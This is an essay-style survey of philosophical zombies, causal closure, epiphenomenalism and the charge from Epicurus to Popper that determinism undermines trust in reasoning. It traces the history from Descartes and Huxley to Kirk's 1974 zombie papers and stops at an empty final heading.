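# Philosophical zombies and whether a deterministic reasoner can trust its belief in its own experience

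## What zombies, physicalism and determinism are

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that matches a conscious person atom for atom and lives under the same laws of physics, but has no experience at all. Philosophers of mind use the idea mainly to attack physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, including those about experience. They disagree about whether zombies could have existed, perhaps in a very different universe, and what would follow if so, though hardly anyone believes that zombies do exist.

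Zombies also raise a question about self-knowledge. When a person thinks about her own mind, her zombie copy's brain would go through the same steps as hers, and the copy would say in the same words that it is conscious. It is then unclear why she should trust her own claim to be conscious. An older, related objection, which doesn't involve zombies, is that nobody could rationally trust any belief if determinism were true. Determinism is the claim that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens.

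### Experience and the physical world

When a woman drinks coffee, molecules from the cup reach receptors on her tongue and in her nose, signals travel to her brain, and she remarks that the coffee is bitter. A physiologist could in principle trace every step from outside. But there is also something it is like for her to taste the coffee. This felt side of mental life is called experience or, technically, phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2003) that people also use the word "conscious" more loosely, for the ability to tell stimuli apart, to report on one's own internal states or to control one's behaviour. A zombie would have all of those abilities.

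Most physicalists accept that people have experiences, such as the taste of coffee, just as they accept that there are elephants and economies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physicalism, they hold that such things either are physical or supervene on the physical, which means that they could not have differed without some physical difference. The encyclopedia's *Zombies* entry illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which God creates the entire physical universe. Physicalists have to say that God then has nothing more to do for people to have feelings.

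Now suppose that the cup is too hot and the woman snatches her hand away. Causal closure is the claim that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. If it is true, then the nerve signals and muscle contractions are enough to move her hand, and nothing non-physical has to help. (Where the physics involves chance, philosophers usually weaken "sufficient": earlier physical events fix the odds of what happens next, and nothing non-physical shifts them.)

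Physicalists can say that the pain is itself physical, so it moves the hand just as it seems to. Anyone who thinks experience is non-physical has a harder choice. According to epiphenomenalism, the brain causes experience but experience has no physical effects, so the pain accompanies the movement without contributing to it. According to interactionism, experience does have physical effects, so causal closure is false, and a physicist who tracked every particle in the woman's body would find something that earlier physical events did not account for. Chalmers thinks physics leaves more room for interactionism than its critics suppose. On the standard formulation of quantum mechanics, a measurement causes a special, non-deterministic change in a system's state, and physicists have no agreed definition of measurement.

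Two other positions fit less neatly into this scheme. Russellian monists, named after Bertrand Russell, hold that physics describes only the structure of matter, and that matter's intrinsic nature gives rise to experience. For example, physicists characterise mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration, and not by what it is in itself. Illusionists hold that experience, as philosophers usually describe it, only seems to exist.

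Determinism comes from a separate debate, over free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives the standard definition, which amounts to saying that everything true of the world at one moment, together with all the laws of nature, logically implies everything true of it at any other moment. This does not mean that anyone could work out the prediction. Determinism also differs from the claim that every event has a cause, since a cause may only make an event likely. Older authors routinely treated the two claims as one. Determinism and physicalism are independent too. Non-physical minds could obey strict deterministic laws, and a purely physical world, perhaps ours, could have laws that leave some things to chance.

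### Zombies and robots

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), the book that did most to put zombies at the centre of the subject, Chalmers describes zombies that are awake, pay attention to things and can report what is going on in their own heads, but there is nothing it is like to be one. Zombies in films shamble about and have trouble with conversation, but Chalmers remarks that they may have experience, since there could well be something it tastes like for them to eat their victims.

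A robot that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience is a much smaller problem for physicalists than a zombie. If the robot runs on silicon chips, it differs physically from the person, and that difference may explain why it has no experience. Many physicalists accept that a machine could match human behaviour, or even copy the causal organisation of a brain neuron by neuron in some other material, and still feel nothing. They cannot accept the same of a zombie, because it has the same neurons as a person, with the same chemistry inside them, so no physical difference could explain its lack of experience.

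The zombie must also obey the same physics as we do, and causal closure must hold. If it moved only because a spirit moved its limbs, its lack of experience would have no bearing on whether physical processes are enough for experience in us. Philosophers therefore often prefer to consider a zombie world, a universe physically identical to ours in which nobody has ever felt anything. Its inhabitants still write books about consciousness, and some of them defend the zombie argument.

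### Three kinds of possibility

Whether such a world is possible depends on the sense of "possible". Something is naturally possible if it could happen without breaking the actual laws of nature. Chalmers gives the example of a cubic mile of gold, which nobody has ever assembled but no law forbids. A stable cubic mile of uranium-235 is naturally impossible, because it would explode.

There is little disagreement about whether zombies are possible in this sense. Chalmers himself expects that any physical replica of him in the actual world would be conscious. He can believe this without being a physicalist, as his comparison with a gas shows. In an ideal gas, pressure, volume and temperature obey the law pV = KT, where K is a constant, so the temperature and volume of one mole of the gas determine its pressure. But K could have had a different value, and then the same temperature and volume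 would have gone with a different pressure. Brains and experience may likewise go together reliably, but only because of a law that could have been different. To rule this out, physicalists need zombies to be impossible in a stronger sense than the natural one.

Logical possibility is the most permissive kind of possibility. Under the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. In the zombie debate, philosophers usually also consider the meanings of words, so a married bachelor counts as logically impossible. A mile-high unicycle is far-fetched but counts as logically possible, because nobody can find a contradiction in its description.

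Conceivability is a related notion. Something is conceivable if it cannot be ruled out a priori, meaning by reasoning alone, without observation. This depends on the best possible reasoning, not on what a particular person happens to notice. For example, a schoolchild may see nothing wrong with the idea that pi is a fraction of two whole numbers, but a proof rules it out, so it is not conceivable in this sense.

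Metaphysical possibility lies between natural and logical possibility. Something is metaphysically possible if it is true in some way the world could have been, even under other laws of nature. Philosophers call a complete way the world could have been a possible world, and they call a truth necessary if it holds in every possible world. In the 1970s, Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that reasoning alone cannot establish every necessary truth. The standard example is water.

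For thousands of years, people knew water as the clear liquid in rivers and rain without knowing what it was made of. They couldn't have learned that by thinking about the word. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, which makes it an a posteriori truth, one that people can know only by investigation. Philosophers imagine a world whose rivers and seas hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, which they label XYZ. On Kripke's view, that world has no water. Given that water is in fact H2O, there is no possible world in which it is anything else. So "water is H2O" is a necessary truth, even though nobody could have known it without doing some chemistry.

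The reasoning depends on how certain words refer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Varieties of Modality* (2012) explains with proper names. When someone says that Al Gore would never have been vice president if Bill Clinton had picked a different running mate, "Al Gore" refers to the actual man, in a situation where he never held the office. Words such as "water" and "gold" work the same way. When we use them to describe other possible worlds, they still refer to the actual substance, which keeps its essential make-up in those worlds. Gold is necessarily the element with atomic number 79, and that too was a discovery.

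On this account the three kinds of possibility come apart as follows.

| | Naturally possible | Metaphysically possible | Logically possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cubic mile of gold | yes | yes | yes |
| A stable cubic mile of uranium-235 | no | yes | yes |
| Water that is not H2O | no | no | yes |
| A married bachelor | no | no | no |
| A zombie | almost certainly not | disputed | disputed |

Not everyone would fill in the table this way. Some philosophers think the laws of nature are metaphysically necessary, which would make the first two columns the same. Chalmers thinks the second and third columns describe a single space of possible worlds. In his view, the XYZ-world is possible, and the puzzle about water arises because we can describe that world in two ways, depending on whether we suppose it is the actual one.

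Physicalism can be defined more exactly in terms of possible worlds, as the view that any possible world physically identical to ours contains everything ours does, including experience. Such a world could also contain something extra, such as a few non-physical angels, even if our own world is wholly physical. Chalmers therefore restricts the definition to positive facts, which are those that stay true whatever is added to the world. The world with angels still has all of our pains and tastes of coffee, whereas a zombie world has none of them.

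### Three arguments

The zombie argument proper, which Chalmers put in its best-known form in 1996, goes from the idea of a zombie to a conclusion about what the world contains:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about experience.
4. So physicalism is false.

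Another argument keeps the zombie and turns it on the person who imagined it. Go back to the woman with the coffee, and give her a zombie twin, the zombie that duplicates her in particular. Both of them say "I am having an experience". Whether the twin believes what it says is a matter of dispute, so it helps to have a neutral name, phenomenal judgment, for the state that they share and that leads each of them to say it. The argument then runs:

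1. Physical steps in the twin's brain produce its phenomenal judgment, and the twin has no experience.
2. The same steps take place in the woman's brain and, given causal closure, are enough to produce hers.
3. So she would have made the same judgment by the same steps if she had had no experience.
4. So it is unclear what entitles her to trust it.

Chalmers discusses a version of this as an objection to epiphenomenalism. The story stipulates that the woman has experience, so she is not a zombie and what she says is true. The problem is whether she has the right to be confident of it.

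The older objection is that if determinism is true, nobody is entitled to trust any belief, including the belief in determinism, because the past and the laws of nature would have settled what each person believes before anyone weighed any reasons.

These are three different arguments, and people often run them together, usually by saying that our thoughts are only atoms obeying laws. If the zombie argument works, physicalism is false regardless of anyone's beliefs. The argument from the zombie twin concerns only beliefs about one's own experience. It doesn't affect the woman's judgment that the cup is hot, because her twin makes the same judgment and in both cases a hot cup caused it. The argument doesn't depend on determinism either. If a chance event in her brain went one way, the matching event in her twin's brain went the same way, because the twin is a duplicate by definition. The argument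 does depend on causal closure, which interactionists deny. The charge against determinism extends to beliefs about arithmetic and the weather, and it applies just as much to determinists who think that zombies are impossible.

In both of the last two arguments, the critic tries to show that a view is self-undermining, meaning that if it were true, we would lose our reasons for believing it. This is a serious objection, but it does not show that the view is false. For example, someone might seem to remember swallowing a pill that scrambles the memory. If she did swallow it, her memory is no longer good evidence that she did, but she may still have swallowed it.

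## Epicurus to Popper: whether a determinist can trust any reasoning

The charge that determinists undermine their own beliefs goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–270 BC). He said that someone who thinks everything happens by necessity cannot criticise a person who disagrees, since on that view the disagreement happens by necessity too. *Determinism and Judgment* (Zanetti, 2019) places this remark at the start of the tradition.

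Suppose a determinist tells her neighbour he is a fool to believe in free will. If the past and the laws of nature settled long ago that he would believe in it, her complaint seems unfair. This is a problem for determinists who blame people for their opinions, but she can drop the blame and still say he is wrong, as she might say a thermometer is wrong. She can also keep arguing with him, because hearing an argument may cause him to change his mind. The saying has no bearing on whether determinism is true, since people could still criticise each other unfairly in a world where everything happened by necessity.

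In a second passage, from *On Nature*, Epicurus goes further and complains that the believer in necessity argues as if his opponent were responsible for talking nonsense. Chevarie-Cossette (2019), in *Is Free Will Scepticism Self-Defeating?*, takes the underlying idea to be that reasoning requires free will. If it does, a determinist who thinks that nobody has free will cannot claim to have reasoned her way to that view. This argument does not threaten determinists who think that free will and determinism are compatible.

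Chevarie-Cossette also gives grounds for doubting that reasoning requires free will. It seems possible to believe rationally that 2 + 2 = 4 without having any free will. Someone who cannot resist a knockdown argument is not being irrational. A heroin addict in rehabilitation acts rationally in taking the safe dose that a doctor gives her, even if she could not have refused it. So anyone who claims that a determinist cannot trust reasoning has to explain why necessity would undermine it, and several people tried to do so in the twentieth century.

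### Atoms and black dogs

In 1927, the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true. They might be "sound chemically", but that would not make them "sound logically". He would therefore have no reason to believe that his brain consisted of atoms. Victor Reppert (2023) quotes the passage in full in *Haldane vs. Haldane*.

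In *Why I am a Materialist*, Haldane (1940) recalls that he treated himself in the laboratory as a chemical system. Dogs that drink dilute hydrochloric acid get rid of part of it as ammonium chloride, so he reasoned that eating ammonium chloride would make him more acidic, and when he tried it, it did. But he could see no guarantee that thoughts which obeyed the laws of chemistry would also be logical, and he concluded, rather reluctantly, that mind came before matter.

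By 1940 he was a materialist. He credited Friedrich Engels and Lenin, who held that our minds reflect nature truly up to a point, and he added an example from physiology. When something presses harder on the skin, the nerve from that spot fires more often, so the nerve copies one aspect of the world. This helps explain how a physical brain could perceive things, but not how it could get from premises to a conclusion that follows from them. Reppert points out that the 1940 essay doesn't answer the specific argument of 1927.

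The argument became famous through C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar and Christian writer, who quoted Haldane in his book *Miracles* (1947). Lewis compared two men who think a dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other was bitten by a black dog as a child, and this dog is black. Both histories explain the man's belief, but the second discredits it. Lewis's general rule was that a thought is worthless if irrational causes fully explain it. He then applied the rule to naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. He argued that nature isn't rational, so if it produces every thought, every thought is worthless, including the thought that naturalism is true.

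Naturalism is not the same as determinism, since a naturalist can believe in chance. But Haldane and Lewis reason in much the same way, and against determinism their reasoning comes to this:

1. If determinism is true, earlier causes were enough to produce every belief that anyone holds.
2. If earlier causes were enough to produce a belief, the reasons in its favour did not help to produce it.
3. If the reasons in favour of a belief did not help to produce it, it is true only by luck, if it is true at all.
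4. Nobody is entitled to trust a belief that is true only by luck, if at all.
5. So if determinism is true, nobody is entitled to trust any belief, including the belief in determinism.

Premise 1 just spells out what determinism means for beliefs. Critics have attacked each of the other three.

### Causes and grounds

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe read a reply to Lewis at the Oxford Socratic Club on 2 February 1948, arguing that he had attacked naturalism badly. *What Lewis really did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) reports that she also thought naturalism untenable.

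She first objected that Lewis had called all natural causes irrational, when most of them are only non-rational. A chemical reaction in the brain, unlike a phobia, is neither sensible nor foolish. As *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) summarises her point, we distrust causes such as phobias because we have observed them producing unreliable beliefs. That gives us no reason to distrust every non-rational cause. Such a reason would also be hard to find, because we have to trust some beliefs to show that another is wrong.

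Her main objection concerned the word "because". Someone who asks why a woman thinks the dog is dangerous may want her grounds, which are the muzzle and the behaviour of the messengers, or the causes of her belief, which a physiologist could describe as events in her brain. Anscombe held that these two explanations do not compete, so the muzzle remains as good a reason as before, however complete the physiologist's account is. Similarly, a mathematician can check whether a proof works without scanning its author's brain. This amounts to rejecting premise 4. Even if a belief came about by luck, a person can examine its grounds and trust it on that basis.

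Lewis accepted a good deal of this. When he revised *Miracles* for the 1960 edition, he replaced the last ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones, and he stopped calling natural causes irrational there. But he thought the distinction between grounds and causes strengthened the case against naturalism. *Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis* (Reppert, 2021) quotes the new version, in which Lewis observes that a belief is an event, so a naturalist must regard it as one link in a chain of causes stretching back to the beginning of time. He asks how good grounds could then help cause the belief, or how a lack of grounds could prevent it.

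His worry is real. A juror might decide that a defendant is guilty because she dislikes his face. The case file may contain excellent evidence against him, and she may be able to recite it, but the evidence isn't why she believes he is guilty. She would have voted the same way if it had cleared him. If all our beliefs were like hers, checking the grounds for them would not help much, because we would check them as badly as she does.

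In the introduction to *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, a volume of her papers, Anscombe (1981) still thought her criticisms of Lewis's first edition were just, but said that in making them she had not recognized how deep the problem was. She thought nobody had yet answered Lewis's question about how the grounds for a belief are connected with its actually occurring. In 1948 she had also claimed that no one could refute naturalism by arguing that it conflicts with the validity of reasoning, but Reppert finds that she did not repeat this claim in her later comments.

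### The calculator

The juror's belief has no connection with the evidence, but determinism doesn't rule out such a connection. Haldane himself made this point in a 1954 article, "I Repent an Error". According to a summary that Reppert quotes, he argued that computers follow the laws of both physics and logic, and that the brain might do the same. The philosopher A. J. Ayer made a similar point in 1963, using the example of a calculating machine.

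When someone types 17 × 23 into a calculator, the laws of physics and the state of its circuits determine that it will display 391. A simple digital multiplier works in powers of two, so it treats 17 as 16 + 1. It shifts the binary pattern for 23 four places to the left to get 368, then adds 23 to get 391. If the person had typed 18 instead of 17, different switches would have closed, and the calculator would have treated 18 as 16 + 2, added 368 and 46, and displayed 414. The laws of arithmetic exert no force on the electrons in the circuits. The output still tracks the arithmetic, in the sense that an engineer has arranged the circuits so that when the input changes, the output changes in the way arithmetic requires.

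A broken calculator that prints 391 whatever anyone types will give the right answer to 17 × 23, but only by luck. A working calculator doesn't get the answer by luck, yet physics determines its output just as strictly, so determinism can't be what makes an answer lucky.

This is a problem for premise 3, which says that a belief is true only by luck if the reasons for it did not help produce it. The working calculator's circuits were enough to produce its answer, yet the answer was no accident. One could defend premise 3 by saying that the rules of arithmetic did help produce the answer, through the engineer who had them in mind. But that casts doubt on premise 2, because it means something can help produce a result even though later physical causes are enough to produce it.

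Tracking also gives a partial answer to Lewis. A paper on the Internet Infidels website attributes to him the thought that, if naturalism is true, removing the grounds for a conclusion would not stop the causal process from producing it. But the muzzle is part of the causal process, and the argument would follow if the grounds stood outside it. If the dog had worn no muzzle and the messengers had walked happily up the path, different light would have reached the woman's eyes, different signals would have reached her brain, and she would not have thought the dog dangerous, so a lack of grounds can prevent a belief. Arithmetic is a little different. Because 17 × 23 could not have been anything other than 391, one has to vary the question and see whether the answer varies correctly.

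James Jordan, who defended the charge against determinism in 1969, thought the comparison with calculators was unfair. People build calculators to fit the rules of arithmetic, but if determinism were true, he argued, the causes of human beliefs would fit the standards of good reasoning only by chance, and people could not recognise their own mistakes. Boyle, Grisez and Tollefsen opposed determinism, but in *Determinism, Freedom, and Self-Referential Arguments* (1972) they said that Jordan had begged the question. In their view, a determinist could explain how people became able to find the truth, for instance by showing that this ability helped our ancestors to survive.

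Lewis had already objected in 1947 that this explanation is circular, since we know about natural selection only by reasoning. It would be circular if it were meant to prove, from nothing, that reasoning works. But nobody has such a proof, and Lewis said that every argument about the validity of thought relies on that validity. The determinist only has to show that determinism gives us no special cause for doubt.

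The calculator prints the right answer, but it has no reason to think the answer is right, because it doesn't think. A child could learn to shift and add binary patterns without knowing that she was multiplying, and her answers would be as reliable as the calculator's. If someone told her that the pattern she had just written stood for 17 × 23, it would be harder to say whether she had a reason to believe it or just a reliable habit. Some philosophers hold that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. Others think that a person must also understand how her evidence supports her conclusion. A determinist can accept the stricter standard and say that understanding is also something brains do under deterministic laws. That may be right, but the calculator doesn't show it, since it understands nothing.

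### Is determinism self-refuting?

The argument above is meant to show that determinism is self-undermining. Boyle and his colleagues wanted to show something stronger, that determinism is self-refuting. A claim is self-refuting if either the claim itself or the act of making it is enough to show that it is false. Their example is someone who says "I can't utter a sentence in English".

Chevarie-Cossette illustrates the difference with an imaginary student, Tommy. If Tommy believes that he has no beliefs, he must be wrong, because he has that one. If he believes that he won't form any justified beliefs all day, he may be right, but then this belief isn't justified. Chevarie-Cossette calls both beliefs self-defeating, and keeps "self-refuting" for propositions and arguments. Tommy's second belief has the same defect that Haldane found in the belief that atoms determine all our thoughts.

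Boyle and his colleagues count as determinism any theory on which people are always mistaken in thinking that they choose freely between alternatives, even if the theory gives chance a part. Their argument begins with somebody who feels that she makes free choices and sees no need to explain the feeling away. The determinist tells her that she ought to prefer a simpler account of human action, one without a special power of choice. This "ought" comes from a rule of simplicity such as Ockham's razor, the rule against multiplying entities needlessly. Boyle and his colleagues argue that this rule cannot just be advice about how to get what one wants, and that it rests on a norm that binds people unconditionally. They think such a norm is incompatible with determinism, because it makes sense to tell people what they ought to do only if they are free to do it or not. They conclude that a determinist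 who urges others to accept determinism relies on a norm that makes the theory false.

A determinist can reply that standards of correctness don't require freedom. A faulty calculator that prints 390 for 17 × 23 is wrong, even though it could not have printed anything else. Perhaps a person who ignores the simpler theory has gone wrong in a similar way. After 2018, a central issue in the debate was whether believers have duties in some stronger sense that they could fulfil only if they were free.

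In *Two Recent Self-Referential Arguments*, Smith makes a different objection to a later version of the argument, from a book by the same three philosophers. They argue that the norms of rationality do not exclude free choice, and that therefore nobody can rationally affirm determinism. Smith replies that a determinist can agree that belief in free choice violates no norm, but still reject that belief because she thinks it is false or the arguments for it are too weak.

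The philosopher Patricia Churchland's paper "Is Determinism Self-Refuting?" (*Mind*, 1981) criticizes, among others, John Eccles, a Nobel-winning brain scientist who believed in a non-physical mind. Eccles had argued that if determinism were true, people's reasoning in its favour would be an automatic response of nervous systems built by their genes and shaped by conditioning. Churchland answered, in a passage that Smith quotes, that determinism implies that people's reasoning has causes, not that they don't reason.

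This contradicts premise 2, which says that reasons can't help to produce a belief if earlier causes are enough to produce it. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had also rejected that premise. In a 1971 passage that Boyle and his colleagues quote, he says that a belief is warranted when a person accepts it in response to her awareness of supporting evidence, and he counts that awareness among the belief's causes. On this view, the man who noticed the muzzle and the man with the phobia both have beliefs with sufficient causes, and the difference between them is what those causes are. Grünbaum added that without definite causes we would have no reason to accept one belief as a correct description of the world instead of another picked arbitrarily.

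Churchland compared Eccles's argument with one a vitalist might give. Vitalists held that living things contain a non-physical vital spirit, so a vitalist could say that anyone who denies the spirit must be dead and therefore cannot argue. This reply is plainly mistaken, because the opponent has a different account of what it is to be alive. Determinists likewise have a different account of reasoning from Eccles's.

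Smith thinks Churchland was unfair to write as if her opponents had to regard reasoned behaviour as uncaused, since they can allow that it has causes as long as those causes are not sufficient for it. But Smith agrees with her, against Eccles, that anyone who says sufficient causes exclude reasoning needs an independent argument for that claim.

In a passage from 1972 that Chevarie-Cossette quotes, the philosopher Karl Popper says that physical determinism must explain all our reactions, including what look to us like beliefs based on argument, by "purely physical conditions". So if determinism is true, we are deceiving ourselves when we think that the logical force of an argument persuaded us of it. Popper concluded that determinism, if true, is "not arguable". This conclusion makes determinism self-undermining rather than self-refuting, because it allows that determinism could be true.

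Popper developed the argument in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977), which he wrote with Eccles, and again in 1982. Knaster notes in *How the Self-Defeating Argument Against Determinism Defeats Itself* (1986) that Popper's version draws on Haldane. Popper replied to Churchland in *Mind* in 1983, in a paper with the same title as hers.

Popper's objection is really to causal closure, the view that physical events need no non-physical causes, rather than to determinism. If some brain events happened by chance, arguments would have no more influence than before. A physicalist can answer that hearing and following an argument are themselves physical events, so "purely physical conditions" may include them. The argument's logical force isn't a brain event, but the physicalist can say that it doesn't need to be, as long as the brain responds differently to good and bad arguments, as the calculator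 responds differently to 17 and 18. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that responding in this way falls short of having a reason. Epiphenomenalists can't defend their belief that they have experiences in the same way, because they think experience has no effect on the brain, which therefore can't respond to it.

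## From conscious automata to zombies, 1874 to 1980

Epiphenomenalism grew out of an older question about how much of human behaviour a machine could reproduce. In 1637, René Descartes imagined a machine that looked and acted like a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it could be distinguished from a person because it couldn't use language creatively or act appropriately in every kind of situation. Descartes knew only the machines of the seventeenth century, and he concluded that people must have immaterial minds that act on their brains. In his view, if a woman lost her immaterial mind, her heart would keep beating and she might walk or sing, but she could no longer hold a conversation. Since he believed a human body would not work properly without a mind, he had no reason to ask whether zombies were possible.

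He thought animals were different because physical mechanisms explained everything they did. His followers concluded that animals felt nothing. The English biologist T. H. Huxley (1874), in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, quotes Nicolas Malebranche, who wrote in 1689 that dogs and cats eat without pleasure and cry out without pain.

Huxley also quotes Charles Bonnet, an eighteenth-century naturalist from Geneva who extended the idea to people. Bonnet supposed that God could make an automaton that copied everything a man does, including the hidden motions in his brain that give rise to ideas. He regarded words as motions of the ear and the voice, so the automaton would produce judgments and arguments too. This soulless automaton is very nearly a zombie. To turn it into a man, Bonnet thought, one would only have to add a soul that watched its movements and believed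 itself to be their author.

### Huxley's conscious automata

Huxley gave his paper as a lecture to the British Association in Belfast in August 1874. By then many scientists thought that physics could explain every physical event that had an explanation, and physiologists were starting to explain behaviour in the same way. Huxley agreed with Descartes that animals are machines, but he held that they are conscious ones, as The Spectator reported that week. He thought it very unlikely that consciousness had appeared suddenly in human beings, with nothing like it in other species.

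Some of Huxley's evidence came from damaged nervous systems. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain still hops, swims and croaks when someone strokes its back, and Huxley took it to be unconscious. He also described a French ex-sergeant with a brain injury who, for a day or so every few weeks, showed no sign of pain from pins or electric shocks and would drink strong vinegar without a grimace. Yet he dressed himself, sang three songs perfectly and wrote to his general to ask for a medal. As he wrote, his doctor kept pulling away the top sheet, so the last sheet had only his signature on it. He then went back over the blank page, moving his lips as if reading, and put in corrections where the words would have been.

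Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the sergeant was unconscious. Even if he was, the case doesn't show that experience has no effect on behaviour, because the sergeant didn't behave like a healthy man. He stumbled into obstacles and ignored a lit match in front of his eyes. One would expect such lapses if experience normally helps guide behaviour, though the brain injury alone could also explain them.

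Huxley's main argument was simpler. When someone pricks herself with a pin, a change in her nervous system comes before the pain. He thought this gave us as good a reason to say that the brain causes pain as we have for any other claim about causes. But he saw no evidence that experience ever causes anything in the brain. He compared it to a locomotive's steam-whistle, which sounds while the engine works but has no influence on the machinery. In his view, the feeling of deciding to raise an arm is a sign of the brain state that raises the arm, not a cause of the movement. He concluded that "we are conscious automata," though he added that we are free in the sense that we can often do as we like.

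The pin is better evidence that changes in the nerves cause pain than that pain has no effect on the body. Pain follows the change in the nerves, but a cry also follows the pain, so someone who takes the first sequence as a sign of causation needs a reason not to take the second the same way. Causal closure would provide one, provided that pain is not physical.

### James's objections

The American psychologist William James was once drawn to this view. As a medical student in 1869, he began an essay complaining that writers on the brain kept bringing feelings into their explanations of how it works. He soon stopped, because he realised he had no proof that feelings didn't belong there. In *Are We Automata?* (1879), he argued that experience does affect behaviour, and he returned to the subject in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890).

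James thought few people had grasped how radical Huxley's view was. If it is true, someone who knew everything about Shakespeare's nervous system and surroundings could explain why his hand made each mark and erasure in the manuscript of *Hamlet* without mentioning a single thought. James also pointed out that, on this view, feelings could not cause each other. When a woman considers some premises and then believes the conclusion, her awareness of the premises doesn't produce her belief. One brain event causes the next, and each produces its own conscious state. Her reasoning might still be reliable, since the brain events could follow the logic as a calculator's circuits follow arithmetic. But her experience would contribute nothing to her reasoning, even when she was reasoning about that experience.

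James's first objection to the view came from evolution. Consciousness seems to have developed gradually in animals, like an organ that has a use, and it can only be useful if it affects what an animal does. A simple nervous system does a few things dependably. A complex brain can respond to very slight differences in its surroundings, which also makes it easy to tip into doing the wrong thing, and James compared its actions to throws of dice. He suggested that consciousness loads the dice in the animal's favour. This would explain why consciousness is most intense when we hesitate, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes a habit.

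An epiphenomenalist can reply that evolution preserves useless features when they come with useful ones. Blood is red because it contains haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, but the redness doesn't help circulation. Experience might come with complex brains in the same way, and more of it might come with the extra brain activity involved in hesitating. James conceded in 1879 that a complex brain might act appropriately, on average, without help from consciousness.

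James's argument about pleasure and pain is harder to answer. Burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad, and food and rest feel good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can explain this. James remarked that an animal that enjoyed suffocating enough to put its head under water would live for four or five minutes. But if feelings have no effects, an animal that felt delight when it was burnt would pull away as fast as any other, and natural selection could not eliminate it. Epiphenomenalists have to say that the laws linking brains to experience just happen to attach pain to damage, which could be true but leaves the match unexplained. Physicalists don't have this problem, because on their view pain is a brain process and has effects like any other.

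### Stout's world without experience

In 1931, the British philosopher G. F. Stout argued that if epiphenomenalism is true, we should find it quite credible that everything else could have been the same if nobody had ever felt anything. Human bodies would still have made bridges and telephones, written books, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism. Stout considered this incredible, at least to common sense, and offered it as a reason to reject epiphenomenalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes the passage, identifies the world he described as a zombie world.

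An epiphenomenalist can answer that our laws of nature rule out such a world. But she must still accept that experience played no part in building the bridges. If the only objection to this is that it defies common sense, she may reply that common sense has been wrong before.

The arguments about materialism are more awkward for her than the bridges. People argue about materialism partly because they have experiences and wonder how to fit them into the physical world. In Stout's world the same arguments go on in the same words, but nobody has any experiences. If that is possible, then our own experiences aren't needed to explain why we talk about them. Shoemaker turned this into an argument about knowledge in 1975, but by then other philosophers had already used creatures like Stout's as evidence against physicalism.

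### The imitation man, pain and the first zombies

In the 1950s and 1960s, several physicalists defended the identity theory, which holds that each kind of experience is a kind of brain process. Their stock example was that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. The physiology is crude, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In 1970, Keith Campbell objected by describing an "imitation man", whose brain states match ours in all their physical and chemical properties but who feels no pain and sees no colours. If such a man is possible, the brain states can occur without the experiences, so the two can't be the same.

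Campbell, like others who used such examples in the 1970s, mostly assumed they were possible. He also accepted that if experience has no physical effects, nobody can be certain that anyone else has any. Many philosophers would consider this an objection to a theory, but Campbell saw it as support, because he thought we really are ignorant of other people's minds.

In lectures he gave in 1970 and published in 1972, Saul Kripke argued for what Campbell had assumed. His argument starts from his view, described earlier for water, that if two names refer to the same thing, there is no possible world in which that thing is distinct from itself. Heat is the motion of molecules, so heat without molecular motion is impossible. Kripke thought it can seem possible because, when we try to imagine it, we really imagine something else, such as a world where people get the sensation of heat from another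 cause. We recognise heat by that sensation, so it is easy to confuse the two.

Now suppose that pain is the firing of C-fibres. It seems possible for C-fibres to fire without any pain, and the identity theorist has to explain why this is an illusion. The explanation that works for heat fails here. It would be that we are really imagining pain without the sensation by which we recognise it, but pain without that sensation isn't pain. We pick out heat by an effect it happens to have on us, whereas we pick out pain "by its immediate phenomenological quality", in Kripke's words, quoted in Shoemaker's *Functionalism and Qualia* (1975). Joseph Levine makes the same point in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* when he says that there is no gap between how conscious states appear and how they are. Kripke concluded that the identity theory was in serious trouble.

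This shows that pain differs from heat and that physicalists can't simply borrow the standard explanation, but it leaves open whether they can find another. Perhaps people think about brain cells and their own pains so differently that they could fail to see that these are the same thing. Kripke's conclusion follows only if an apparent possibility counts as real until somebody explains it away.

Robert Kirk introduced the term "zombie" in two 1974 papers, "Sentience and Behaviour" and "Zombies v. Materialists". He argued that all physicalists, not only identity theorists, have to accept the Entailment Thesis, which is roughly that the physical truths entail all the truths about minds. If he is right, the possibility of a single zombie is enough to refute every form of physicalism. Kirk also gave arguments to support the intuition that zombies are possible. In his later Stanford Encyclopedia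 entry on zombies, he judges that these arguments failed because they relied on much the same intuitions as the idea they were meant to support.

By the end of the 1970s, Kirk had changed his mind about zombies, and he later argued at length that they are not even conceivable. His 1974 papers attracted little attention until Chalmers revived the argument in 1996.

### Could we know that our pains feel like anything?

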